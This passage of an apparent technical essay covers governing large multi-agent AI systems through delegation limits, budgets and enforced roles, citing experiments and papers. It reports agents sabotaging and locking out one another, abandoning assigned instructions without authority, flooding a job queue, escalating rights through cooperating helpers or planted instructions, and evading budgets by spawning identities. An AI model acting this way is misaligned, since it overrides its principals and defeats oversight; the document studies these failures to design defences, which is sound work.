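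Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a policy, and software outside the group applied it to every proposed action. This reduced reserved actions for every model and changed completion rates by at most 4.5 percentage points. The test automatically approved all requests for confirmation, so these figures don't include the time a human would spend answering those requests.

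The other remedy passed a policy down the chain, which each delegating agent could keep or narrow. This eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the attempted actions that the task required, and completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The agents narrowed the policy too much because they could not foresee what later steps would need.

This is evidence against letting agents choose how much authority to withhold, but weaker evidence against the rule in *Bounded Agents*, where software calculates the overlap from fixed roles. The software company could use that overlap as an upper limit and also check each action against the release manager's original request.

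### Can a right reach the wrong agent?

A company may want to know in advance whether any series of delegations could give a billing worker the power to deploy code. Computer scientists have studied this kind of question since the 1970s.

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman described a security system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might act on. Each cell lists rights, and a set of commands changes the table. One command might let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell that did not have it.

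They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. Someone can write commands that make the table imitate any computer program, so that the right leaks exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that always detected leaks could then determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

Some systems can still be proved safe. The difficulty comes from allowing any command, including commands that create new users and programs. If each command makes only a single change to the table, for example, an algorithm can always determine whether the system is safe. Designers of agent systems therefore have good reason to keep their delegation rules simple, especially if agents can start other agents.

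The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder developed at about the same time, has four rules. An agent with a "take" right over another can take any right the other has. An agent with a "grant" right over another can give the other any of its own rights. Agents can also create new agents and give up rights. The time needed to check whether an agent can acquire a particular right grows only in proportion to the size of the graph of agents and rights.

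The answer can be surprising. Suppose the platform lead can grant rights to a worker, and the worker has access to a signing key that the lead should never use. The lead can still get access if the worker cooperates:

1. The lead creates a helper agent, over which it has both take and grant rights.
2. It gives the worker the right to grant things to the helper.
3. The worker grants the helper access to the key.
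4. The lead takes that access from the helper.

The right has passed upwards, although the lead's original grant right pointed only downwards. When every party is an agent that can act, a right can pass along a chain of take or grant rights whichever way they point. The software company's 99 lines of command connect all its agents, so if each line were a grant right, any agent could obtain any right that another agent had. The agents along the way would have to cooperate, but a planted instruction or a shared mistake could make them do so.

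The scope rule prevents this because an agent's role limits the powers it can receive. If the billing worker role excludes deployment, no series of handovers can give a billing worker that power. The company can tell whether an agent could ever gain a power by looking at its role, provided that agents cannot change their own roles.

Mark Miller's object-capability model limits how new links can form. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. An agent can have a capability from the start, obtain one by creating something, or receive some from its own creator. Otherwise, it needs an introduction from an agent that already has links to both it and the thing it wants to reach. Two unconnected groups therefore cannot create a link by themselves.

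Capabilities also solve Hardy's problem, because a user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability to hand to the compiler. But if a capability is a secret code in a language model agent's context, the agent may repeat it in a message, and anyone who reads the message can use it. The governance layer should keep the code and let the agent refer to it by a name that no one else can use.

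### Taking authority back

The company must also be able to withdraw authority. If it suspends the platform lead, orders the lead has already given may still be running, and the lead's ten workers still have the powers it delegated. The governance layer therefore has to record which delegation each power came from, so it can cancel everything that depended on the lead.

Looking up every delegation before every action makes withdrawal almost immediate, but the enforcement point must be able to reach an up-to-date record. Delegations can instead expire automatically. In the complaints example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, they last 900 seconds. If the software company relied only on a 900-second expiry, a suspended agent that acts once a minute could take up to 15 more actions. A one-minute limit would reduce this to one, but renewing the authority of 100 agents would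 then take 6,000 renewals per hour instead of 400.

Even an immediate check leaves a gap. Bucci and Lu point out that a delegation may end while an agent is using it, and that no system can avoid this. They recommend deciding in advance whether actions under way may finish, and how to record them. Stopping a worker halfway through a database change could do more damage than letting it finish.

### Conflicting orders

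Two agents may receive valid orders that cannot both be carried out. If the billing lead's task requires the new date library and the platform lead's task requires the old one, their common superior, the coordinator, can decide. In a tree, any two agents have a common superior. Destefanis and Aste's agents had none to decide for them when they failed to agree on rounding.

Anthropic tested what happens when agents with incompatible orders have no common superior. Three agents running on the same Claude model each had to move the same program from Python to a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and classified the outcomes as force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce, or unresolved.

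With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Greater ability did not always make the agents more peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid this and agreed to a truce.

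The principals may not have wanted a truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. This was a reasonable way to end the conflict, but the agents had no authority to decide which of their instructions to abandon. In many other successful episodes, they explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the decision to someone entitled to make it.

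The agents could lock each other out only because they had broad control over the shared machine. With narrower permissions, each could have prepared its version but not replaced the program or removed another agent's access. Their orders would still have conflicted, but the agents would have had to take the conflict to someone else.

### Power at the top

One objection to a hierarchy is that it concentrates power. In the software company, an attacker who takes over a worker controls one agent, but taking over a lead gives control of 11, and taking over the coordinator gives control of all 100. An attacker who took over an agent at random would control 2.89 agents on average, but a capable attacker will aim for the coordinator.

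Attenuation makes this concentration worse because an agent can delegate only what it has, so the coordinator must hold every power that any worker receives through it. If one worker needs to deploy code, the coordinator needs that power too, even if it never deploys anything itself.

The company could avoid this by having a human give the worker the deployment power directly. But the worker would then have authority from two sources, like Hardy's compiler, and the coordinator might trick it into deploying something. To prevent this, the enforcement point could require both an order from the worker's lead and a human's approval for each deployment.

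Attenuation also does not protect subordinates from their superiors. It keeps a compromised worker from gaining its lead's powers, but a compromised lead can still give its workers harmful orders within their scope. Workers could report suspicious orders through a channel that bypasses their lead, but they may not recognise harmful orders. Checking actions against the original request, as in Xu and colleagues' more successful remedy, seems more promising because it does not rely on what any superior says. However, their groups had no malicious agents, so the remedy has not yet been shown to work against one.

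The low rate of unauthorised actions in Xu and colleagues' peer groups is an argument for giving up hierarchy altogether when a mistake would do serious damage. But those groups had at most eight agents and completed fewer tasks. In a company of 100 agents, peers would also need some other way to settle conflicting orders.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the governance layer as the most valuable target in the system, since whoever controls it controls every agent's authority. The book recommends that several people approve each change to the layer's rules, that administrators receive special access only when they need it, and that nobody be able to alter the layer's log.

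## Budgets: limiting what agents may consume and cause

A worker with permission to run tests can run them ten thousand times without exceeding its authority. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a reported case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. If the spending was steady, a limit of $500 per day would have stopped the agents within three hours.

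*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public bug reports on 21 frameworks for running agents. The cases show that many separate development teams built frameworks that allowed overspending, but not how common it is, because Khan searched specifically for it.

### What a budget can limit

The most obvious budgets limit tokens or money. A company can also limit how many messages an agent sends, how many subagents it starts, how long a chain of delegation may grow, how often agents use a shared resource such as a test server, and how many irreversible effects they cause, such as payments or deletions. It needs separate limits because an action can use very little of one budget and a lot of another, as when an agent deletes a customer database using only a hundred tokens.

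*Bounded Agents* combines six ceilings in what it calls a delegation budget. The examples in the table are for the task of finding out why the date library breaks invoicing:

| Ceiling | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Handovers between the human and the last agent | Three |
| Cumulative blast radius | Total potential damage, with a score from 0 to 1 for each resource | 0.5 |
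| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Two forum posts |
| Sensitivity class | The most confidential data agents may use | Internal code, but no customer records |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions from separate areas | No use of billing data on the public forum |
| Compute cost | Money or tokens spent on computing | 10 million tokens |

Infrastructure outside the agents sets these ceilings at the start of a session and keeps count. The agents cannot negotiate the limits. In tests, the system refused a third money transfer when the limit was two. It also refused an action by an agent further down the chain than the depth ceiling allowed.

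Each action an agent takes subtracts the target system's score from the agent's blast-radius ceiling. Suppose the test system has a score of 0.1 and the customer database a score of 0.4. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 can reach either at first, but after two actions on the test system it has 0.3 left and can no longer reach the database. The agent can do less damage as the session goes on, but harmless work can use up the allowance it needs for an action the task requires.

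### The conservation rule

The central rule for budgets is that what an agent spends plus what it grants to others cannot exceed what it received. If an agent receives R, spends s and grants g_1 to g_k to its k subagents, then

s + g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k ≤ R.

The rule applies separately to each resource that agents use up. It doesn't apply to ceilings such as the sensitivity class, since one agent's access to internal code doesn't reduce the access available to others.

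The 100-agent software company could divide 10 million tokens as follows:

| Agents | Each receives | Each keeps | Each grants | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coordinator | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to each of nine leads | 1,000,000 |
| 9 leads | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 to each of ten workers | 900,000 |
| 90 workers | 90,000 | 90,000 | Nothing | 8,100,000 |

The last column adds up to 10 million, so the company cannot spend more than that, whatever the agents do. A worker caught in a loop can waste at most 0.9% of the total, and a lead that misdirects its whole team can waste 10%.

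Attenuation alone does not guarantee this. If the coordinator gave each lead a ceiling of 10 million tokens, and each lead did the same for its workers, no agent's ceiling would exceed the one above it, but the 100 agents could together spend a billion. Likewise, a coordinator allowed two irreversible effects could give each of nine leads a ceiling of two, for a total of 18. *Bounded Agents* states its budget rule for a single chain, in which each agent inherits the spending of those above it. If the chain branches, a company also has to add up spending across the branches, for example by keeping one shared count for the session.

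Conservation limits total token use, but it doesn't stop a collective from growing too large to be useful. If every agent starts five subagents, four levels of delegation produce 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents, while two levels produce 31. Divided equally, 10 million tokens would give each of the 31 agents about 323,000 tokens but each of the 781 about 12,800, which might barely be enough for an agent to read its instructions and a few files. A depth limit or a minimum grant prevents this. If every new agent must receive at least 50,000 tokens, 10 million tokens can support no more than 200 agents.

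### Keeping the count right

The rule fails if several agents can spend the same tokens, so the enforcement point reserves them before the work starts. In 11 of the cases in Khan's collection, this fault arose when an agent delegated to several others in parallel. Khan reproduced it in a test, where the group overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer versions never overspent, including an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent change the balance at a time.

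Khan's solution uses the programming language Rust to control how programs handle budgets. A program can hand over a budget or split it but cannot copy it, and code that tries to use a budget it has already given away does not compile. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

Lost messages cause a different problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator that may make two payments and grants one each to workers A and B:

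1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The software waits for a while, assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the coordinator.
4. B receives that unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The group has now made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep uncertain payments charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened. At any moment, their ledger must satisfy

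available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

A's unit would go into quarantine after step 2. It could become available again only if the payment service proved that no payment had been made or ever would be. If nobody could find out, the unit would be forfeited. The design kept to the budget in Zhu and Wang's automated checks of small models and simulated crashes, but they did not test it with live agents. It also relies on every payment passing through a gateway that enforces the rules.

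### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan put budgets into a contract between an agent and whoever gives it a task. They write the contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I is the input the agent receives, and O is the output it must deliver. S lists the skills and tools it may use, R sets a ceiling for each resource, and T sets the time limit. Φ contains the criteria for success, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract early, such as reaching any ceiling.

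An orchestrator can issue subcontracts, whose ceilings together cannot exceed its own. It first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total. It then divides the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each part, or according to what the workers request. When workers finish, their unused budgets go into a shared pool:

available = reserve + sum of (b_j − c_j) over all finished workers,

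where b_j is what worker j received and c_j is what it used. If nine of a lead's ten workers finish after using 70,000 of their 90,000 tokens, 180,000 tokens return to the pool. That is enough to triple the last worker's budget.

Agents can exceed a token ceiling because the software enforcing it usually receives the token count for a model call only after the call ends. The software can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one at the ceiling. In one test, an agent with a ceiling of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Capping the length of each reply reduces the excess, but Khan warns that such a cap may not cover hidden reasoning, which is also billed for some models.

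Ye and Tan's main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for changes. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and regular updates on how much they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The pairs solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

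The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the updates or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The 50,000-token ceiling cannot explain it, because use under contract varied so little that no run can have exceeded about 30,000 tokens. Without contracts, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very large runs accounted for much of the token use. A ceiling is most useful for limiting such runs.

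In a second experiment, three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation, which means the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total budget. The agent that used 56,000 tokens was part of this experiment, so correct allocation did not keep every agent within its share. Ratings of the reports varied much less with contracts, but most of that difference came from one very low-rated report written without a contract.

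### A flooded queue

Token budgets would have done little to prevent the flood of job requests in one of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate started background programs that contacted the system 30 times per second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

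An agent uses tokens to write such a program, but the program can then run for hours without using any more. The missing budget was a limit on how often each agent could contact the queue, including requests from any program it had started. At one request per minute instead of 30 per second, the same programs would have made about 1,300 requests. Anthropic doesn't report testing such a limit, so we don't know how many more jobs would have got through.

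A limit on the total number of requests would have worked less well than a limit on the rate, because an agent sending 30 requests per second would use up an allowance of 1,000 in 33 seconds and be unable to submit anything for the rest of the run. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on good practice, but notes that its success would depend on their instructions and their willingness to cooperate, neither of which is needed for a rate limit enforced at the queue.

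### Telescript and Spawn

In the 1990s, General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that travelled between computers on a user's behalf. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes the "permits" that limited these agents. A permit could cap an agent's lifetime, size and computation, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded a limit. An agent could create others only if its permit allowed this, and it had to share its allowance with them. *Info on Telescript*, a mailing-list post, calls secure permits crucial for stopping agents from cloning themselves without limit.

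The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the wider region of the network could each issue a permit. The agent could do only what all its permits allowed, so a shop could protect its computer from a visiting agent even if the owner's permit was generous.

White's sample program is a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse and waits for a price to fall. Before leaving, it limits itself to 90% of its time and computation so that it has enough left to get home. If it breaks this self-imposed limit, the system notifies it instead of destroying it.

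*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), a system built at Xerox, let programs use money to buy time on idle workstations. Each workstation auctioned its next slice of time, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. A large job was a tree of tasks, with funds flowing from the top. A manager at any branch could divide its income among its subtasks as it liked but could neither create nor destroy money, which is another form of the conservation rule. If a task ran past the time it had bought, the system gave it the chance to buy more at the current price and terminated it if it did not.

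Funding was a good way to set priorities. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received computing time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. In another test, an urgent job arrived with 70% of all funding. It waited about two and a half minutes for its first slice of computing time, then got about 60% of the network's resources.

### Fixed caps or prices

Fixed caps are predictable, but they can leave resources with teams that need them less. Suppose the platform team reaches its limit on the software company's test server during an urgent repair, while the billing team has half of its allowance left. If slots on the server were priced instead, the platform lead could outbid the billing lead for the next one, and nobody would have to decide centrally whose work mattered more.

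Prices work only if bidders have limited funds, so they still require budgets. They also favour whoever received the most money, even if its work is not the most important. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) had already proposed auctioning processor time. In that scheme, as Waldspurger and colleagues describe it, bids rise steadily from one auction to the next, so even a program with little money should eventually get its turn.

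Auction prices can be unstable too. In one simple auction, three bidders received $1, $2 and $3 per round. The price averaged $6 but kept swinging between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested dropping the auctions and dividing each resource in proportion to funding, which gives the same average result without the swings.

They also warned that markets of programs may be less stable than markets of people because the programs' opinions are less diverse. This could be a serious problem when agents run on the same model, since they might all bid for one slot and then all abandon it.

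The software company could reasonably use prices for its test server, where the worst outcome is a delay. It should keep fixed caps on harmful effects so that a team with money to spare can't buy permission for a third irreversible payment.

### Unfinished work and hoarding

A hard limit can waste more than it saves if it stops an agent halfway. A worker that runs out of tokens after changing half of the files that use a function leaves the product broken, and another agent has to use tokens working out what happened. Ye and Tan saw a milder version of this in a test with 50 logic puzzles. With a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, the model ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles and solved 70%. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it ran out of time on 10% and solved 86%.

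The shopping agent's 10% reserve is a sensible remedy. A worker with 90,000 tokens would start no new work after using 81,000, and would use the rest to undo its changes or write a handover note. A lead could also top up a worker from the 100,000 tokens it kept, but replacing even one worker's full budget would leave the lead little for its own work.

If running out of budget causes problems, agents have a reason to request more than they need and hold on to it. The closest measurement is of software overestimating what calls will use, not of agents hoarding. Khan's default estimation method reserved an average of 6.2 times what a call actually used, with a median of 2.5 times. If a worker with 90,000 tokens had to reserve six times what each 5,000-token call used, it could run only three calls at once, though its budget would cover 18. A more exact method reserved almost exactly the right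 amount but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

A pool for unused tokens discourages hoarding only if agents must return them. The company could make grants expire unless the agent shows progress, but it would then have to judge progress, which is much harder than counting tokens.

### Agents that cheat the budget

If each agent gets its own allowance, an agent can get a larger total by appearing as several agents. Suppose every agent may send 20 messages per day to other teams. An agent that starts five subagents, each of which starts five more, controls 31 agents and could send 620 messages. Conservation prevents this because the subagents have to share the original 20, as they would have in Telescript.

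An agent can still get around its budget if it can obtain identities that nobody can trace back to it, for example by registering new accounts. White says that Telescript agents could neither hide nor falsify whom they represented. The software company can achieve the same by letting only its governance layer create agents and recording each agent's parent.

An agent could also exhaust someone else's budget. If reading a message counts against the receiver's budget, 450 messages of 200 tokens each would use up a worker's 90,000 tokens. If it counts against the sender's budget instead, the attacker must use as many tokens as the victim would have lost. But a 200-token request can lead the receiver to run 50,000 tokens' worth of tests, and two such requests would more than exhaust its budget. The sender should therefore provide the tokens for any substantial work it requests, or the receiving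 team should set aside a fixed number of tokens for outsiders' requests.

An attacker could also exploit Zhu and Wang's quarantine, because an outside service that accepts requests but never confirms the result would keep the agent's funds locked indefinitely. Zhu and Wang accept this risk because they prioritize staying within the budget over staying available.

### Cheap actions that do great harm

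Limits on effects are meant to catch actions that use few resources but do great damage, yet a simple count of effects treats a $5 payment and a $5 million payment alike. The blast-radius ceiling weights them differently if the company has assigned sensible scores. Even then, an agent's first action can do as much damage as the ceiling allows.

*Bounded Agents* therefore also scores each action separately:

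impact = w_1 × irreversibility + w_2 × blast radius + w_3 × sensitivity of the data.

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights and a threshold. An action that scores above the threshold needs a single-use approval for that exact action. With equal weights, deleting the customer database might score (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.9, while editing a test file might score 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, only the deletion would need approval.

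The cumulative ceiling eventually stops an agent that makes many payments too small to need approval, while the approval threshold applies to a single disastrous deletion that may fit under the ceiling. Both depend on scores that people assign in advance, so a wrong score defeats both. If the company rates a settings file as harmless without realising that it controls production, an agent can take down the product using only a few hundred tokens, well within every budget.

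## Roles: limiting what each agent may do

A role can withhold a power from an agent altogether, whereas a budget only limits how much the agent can do with the powers it has. If a worker's role gives it no access to the production settings, it cannot take down the product by changing them, no matter how many tokens are left in its budget.

A role that exists only in a prompt, such as "You are a meticulous senior code reviewer", is a persona. It influences what the model writes but doesn't change the agent's permissions. If those include editing, the agent can change the code it is reviewing and then approve the result.

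An enforced role limits what an agent can do, because the governance layer blocks any action that isn't on the role's list of permissions. A persona is still useful alongside the role, because that list doesn't include what a reviewer should look for.

### Role-based access control

Ravi Sandhu, Edward Coyne and colleagues set out the standard form of enforced roles in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). An organisation gives permissions to roles and roles to users, but never gives permissions directly to users. When a user starts a session, they activate some or all of their roles, and the session's permissions are

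permissions(session) = union of permissions(r) over all active roles r.

Assigning permissions by role makes them much easier to manage. If the 100-agent software company set 40 kinds of permission agent by agent, it would have 4,000 entries to keep correct. With six roles, it has 240 entries for what the roles may do and 100 that assign agents to roles. It can let every author read a new test log by changing one entry.

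Sandhu and colleagues also allow constraints on who may hold which roles. An organisation can declare two roles mutually exclusive, limit how many users hold a role, or require users to hold one role before they can be given another.

### Separation of duties

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson explained why the same person should not hold certain roles together. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and control fraud and error by dividing each operation among several people. In purchasing, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment. An employee who did all three could pay for goods that never existed. Their most basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing data may not also carry it out.

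The software company could apply this to its code. In each team, six of the ten workers are authors, three are reviewers and one is the merger, which adds approved changes to the main code. The platform lead is the deployer and needs a human's approval for each release.

| Role | May do | May read | May deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Write changes on a separate branch | Its team's code | Its lead and its team's reviewers |
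| Reviewer | Approve or reject changes | All code and test results | Authors and the merger in its team |
| Merger | Add approved changes to the main code | Approved changes and the main code | Its team's reviewers and the deployer |
| Deployer | Put the main code into production | The main code and production settings | Mergers and the human who approves releases |

Four roles form six pairs. The company has to decide which pairs one agent may combine on the same change:

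| Pair | Same agent allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author and reviewer | No | It could approve its own mistakes |
| Author and merger | No | It could slip in unreviewed code while resolving conflicts |
| Author and deployer | No | It would control both the code and the settings under which the code runs |
| Reviewer and merger | Only if merging involves no editing | Otherwise it would approve its own edits |
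| Reviewer and deployer | Yes | Other agents wrote and merged the code |
| Merger and deployer | Only if the governance layer checks that the release matches the approved code | Otherwise it could release unreviewed code |

The company can enforce these rules statically, so that no agent ever holds both roles in a forbidden pair, or dynamically, so that an agent may hold both but not use them on the same change. When the agents were investigating the date library, the platform lead's role allowed it to both edit and deploy code. Under a static rule it would have to give up one of these powers, while under a dynamic rule it could keep both but someone else would have to deploy its edits.

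Dynamic rules make better use of the agents. If all nine authors and reviewers in a team can do either job, each change has eight possible reviewers instead of three, and no agent sits idle when reviews are scarce. But the governance layer must record which agent did what to every change, and two agents could agree to approve each other's work. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random so that partners in fraud cannot count on working together. Random selection here would assign an author its partner one time in eight.

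### Roles as slices of shared data

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* builds roles into the definition of an agent. A human expert first writes an ontology, which is a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field such as medical billing. A language model then derives the roles. It lists the data each process needs to read or write, groups processes that need much the same data, and creates a role for each group. The role's footprint is all the data its processes need:

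footprint(r) = union of footprint(p) over all processes p in role r.

An agent sees only its slice, which is the part of the shared state in its role's footprint. It can propose a change to the state but cannot make one. A program called the meta-agent, which sees the whole state, calculates what the state would be after the change. It then checks the result against a list of invariants (rules that must always hold) and commits, rejects or escalates the change.

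One of the paper's examples shows why one agent needs access to the whole state. An Arizona health programme covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have been drug-free for at least 90 days, but only one every seven days for patients in their first 30 days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test finds opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. A billing agent with the old record would count this as the second of three and treat it as covered. But the quick test has moved the patient to the lower allowance, which the 23 March test has already used up. The laboratory, billing and clinical agents each have part of this information, and the meta-agent can combine the parts.

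The main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every later state. They do because only one kind of step changes the state, and it happens only after the meta-agent has checked every invariant on the result. The theorem therefore holds even if agents hallucinate or an attacker controls them. A second result is that if two states differ only outside an agent's slice, and the agent gets the same outside inputs, it will propose the same action in both. A third is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log and nothing alters earlier entries.

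These guarantees depend on people choosing the right invariants. If the software company required an approval for every release but forgot to forbid self-approval, the meta-agent would let authors approve their own code. The invariants also look only at the state and not at who proposed a change. The company would have to store the author and reviewer of each change c in the state, and then require that

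author(c) ≠ reviewer(c) for every merged change c.

The slices depend just as much on the agents' tools. A search tool that reads every file would show an agent data outside its slice. The mathematics excludes such tools by definition, but a running system has to block them, so the paper recommends adding a separate governance layer. Its author also reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix, which contains the proofs, and that earlier versions of some proofs had errors. An independent check would therefore be worthwhile.

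The design would not suit the software company without major changes:

- It has exactly one agent per role, and the set of agents stays the same for the whole run. The company's 54 authors would need 54 roles, and no agent could start a subagent.
- With no messages between agents, a billing worker could warn the platform lead about the date library only by proposing a change to something in the lead's slice, such as a list of known faults.
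- The proofs for the version with a human reviewer assume that all activity stops until the human decides. With 20 escalations per hour at five minutes each, the company would need 100 minutes of standstill in every hour.

The paper argues that the pause is realistic in its two fields, where colleagues do wait for a doctor or security expert to decide. The invariants don't ensure that agents get anything done, since a meta-agent that rejected every proposal would satisfy all of them. The paper leaves that problem for later work.

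### How often agents overstep their roles

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for running groups of agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure with the help of human experts, and a language model then labelled most of the 1,642 recorded runs. Disobeying a role specification accounted for only 1.5% of failures, while system design problems, the broader category that includes it, made up 44.2%.

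The figure is low partly because the label covers only agents that act outside their assigned job, not agents that do the job badly. A reviewer that approves broken code is within its role, and Cemri and colleagues count that as a failure of verification. They found that agents assigned to check work often checked it only superficially. They also rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software firm, and its success rate rose by 9.4%. Unclear roles therefore probably cause some of the failures counted under other labels.

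The labels are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same outputs and the correct answers, and the models sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure. A different judge could easily double a share as small as 1.5% or reduce it to zero. The 1.5% is also a poor forecast for any particular company, because *MAESTRO* found that different models fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a designer cannot tell from a system's structure which of the 14 failures to expect.

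Agents overstepped much more often in the deeper hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested. Those tests gave agents the means to overstep and counted each time they did, so the results are a better guide to what happens when agents have broader permissions than their jobs require. Enforced roles would prevent many of these actions but not careless reviewing, which seems to be the more common problem in ordinary work.

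### Cursor replaces equals with planners and workers

The fullest account of roles in a large collective comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. The account describes Cursor's own product work and has no controlled comparison or outside check. Cursor also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it began offering long-running agents to paying customers a month after its first account (Cursor, *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

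Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents working on one project, a web browser written from scratch. A longer account by Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, traces the four main designs that Cursor tried:

| Design | Division of work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each claims tasks in a shared file, which it locks while making changes | Most time went on waiting for locks, and nobody took on hard tasks |
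| Fixed pipeline | A planner writes the plan, an executor directs workers, and a judge decides whether to continue | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt |
| Continuous executor | One agent plans, directs workers and decides when to stop | It had too many jobs and neglected several of them |
| Planners and workers | Planners divide the project and may start subplanners, while workers carry out single tasks | Some duplicated work and a steady rate of small errors, which Cursor accepted |

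With the first design, 20 agents achieved about as much as one to three. They held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without holding one. Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes. People in a group without a leader can behave the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents' failures often mirror those of human teams but can be more common.

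In the final design, planners write no code. Each worker has its own copy of the code, communicates with no other agent and returns a single report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes concerns and unexpected findings as well as the result, so planners can change course. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour during a week-long run.

It is unclear how much of this success was due to the roles. Cursor also changed models and prompts along the way, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the surrounding software. Cursor's success does not contradict Anthropic's finding that prompted roles made little difference in its game experiment, because Cursor's software also controlled which tasks each agent received and where its results went, whereas Anthropic's agents could ignore their titles.

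Cursor's roles mainly keep each agent focused on its own part of the work. A planner that never debugs code has more room in its context for the overall goal. The Decoder reports that Cursor attributes the performance of a newer system more to this splitting of context between planners and workers than to parallel work. The roles do not separate duties in Clark and Wilson's sense, because workers add their own changes to the shared code.

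Cursor tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before changes were merged, but it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. At 1,000 commits per hour, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor also tried requiring every commit to be completely correct. One small error could then stop the whole system, because workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin suggests tolerating a low error rate and cleaning up a copy of the code before release.

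This was a reasonable choice for an experimental browser that nobody outside Cursor was meant to use. The software company sends invoices to real customers, so its code needs independent approval at some stage. The company could let authors merge small changes freely and require an independent review only for each release. That would reduce the number of reviews from perhaps hundreds a day to one, but the reviewer would have much more code to check at once and would probably miss more.

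### Does a second role give a second opinion?

Separation of duties assumes that the reviewer will notice what the author missed. The probability that a faulty change gets through is

P(author makes a fault) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the author made it).

Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault and reviewers miss 20% of faults. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's, 2% of changes get through with a fault. Now suppose both agents run on the same model, and half of the author's faults come from a misconception the reviewer shares, so the reviewer misses all of those. It then misses 60% of faults overall (all of one half and 20% of the other), and 6% of changes get through with a fault. The review catches half as many faults as before, even though the company still has two agents and two entries in the log.

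Anthropic's observations are a warning that agents running on one model can make the same choices. Of 30 such agents, 18 chose the same name for a code branch. A shared name is not an error, but Anthropic also observed behavior that is closer to one. When a group of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

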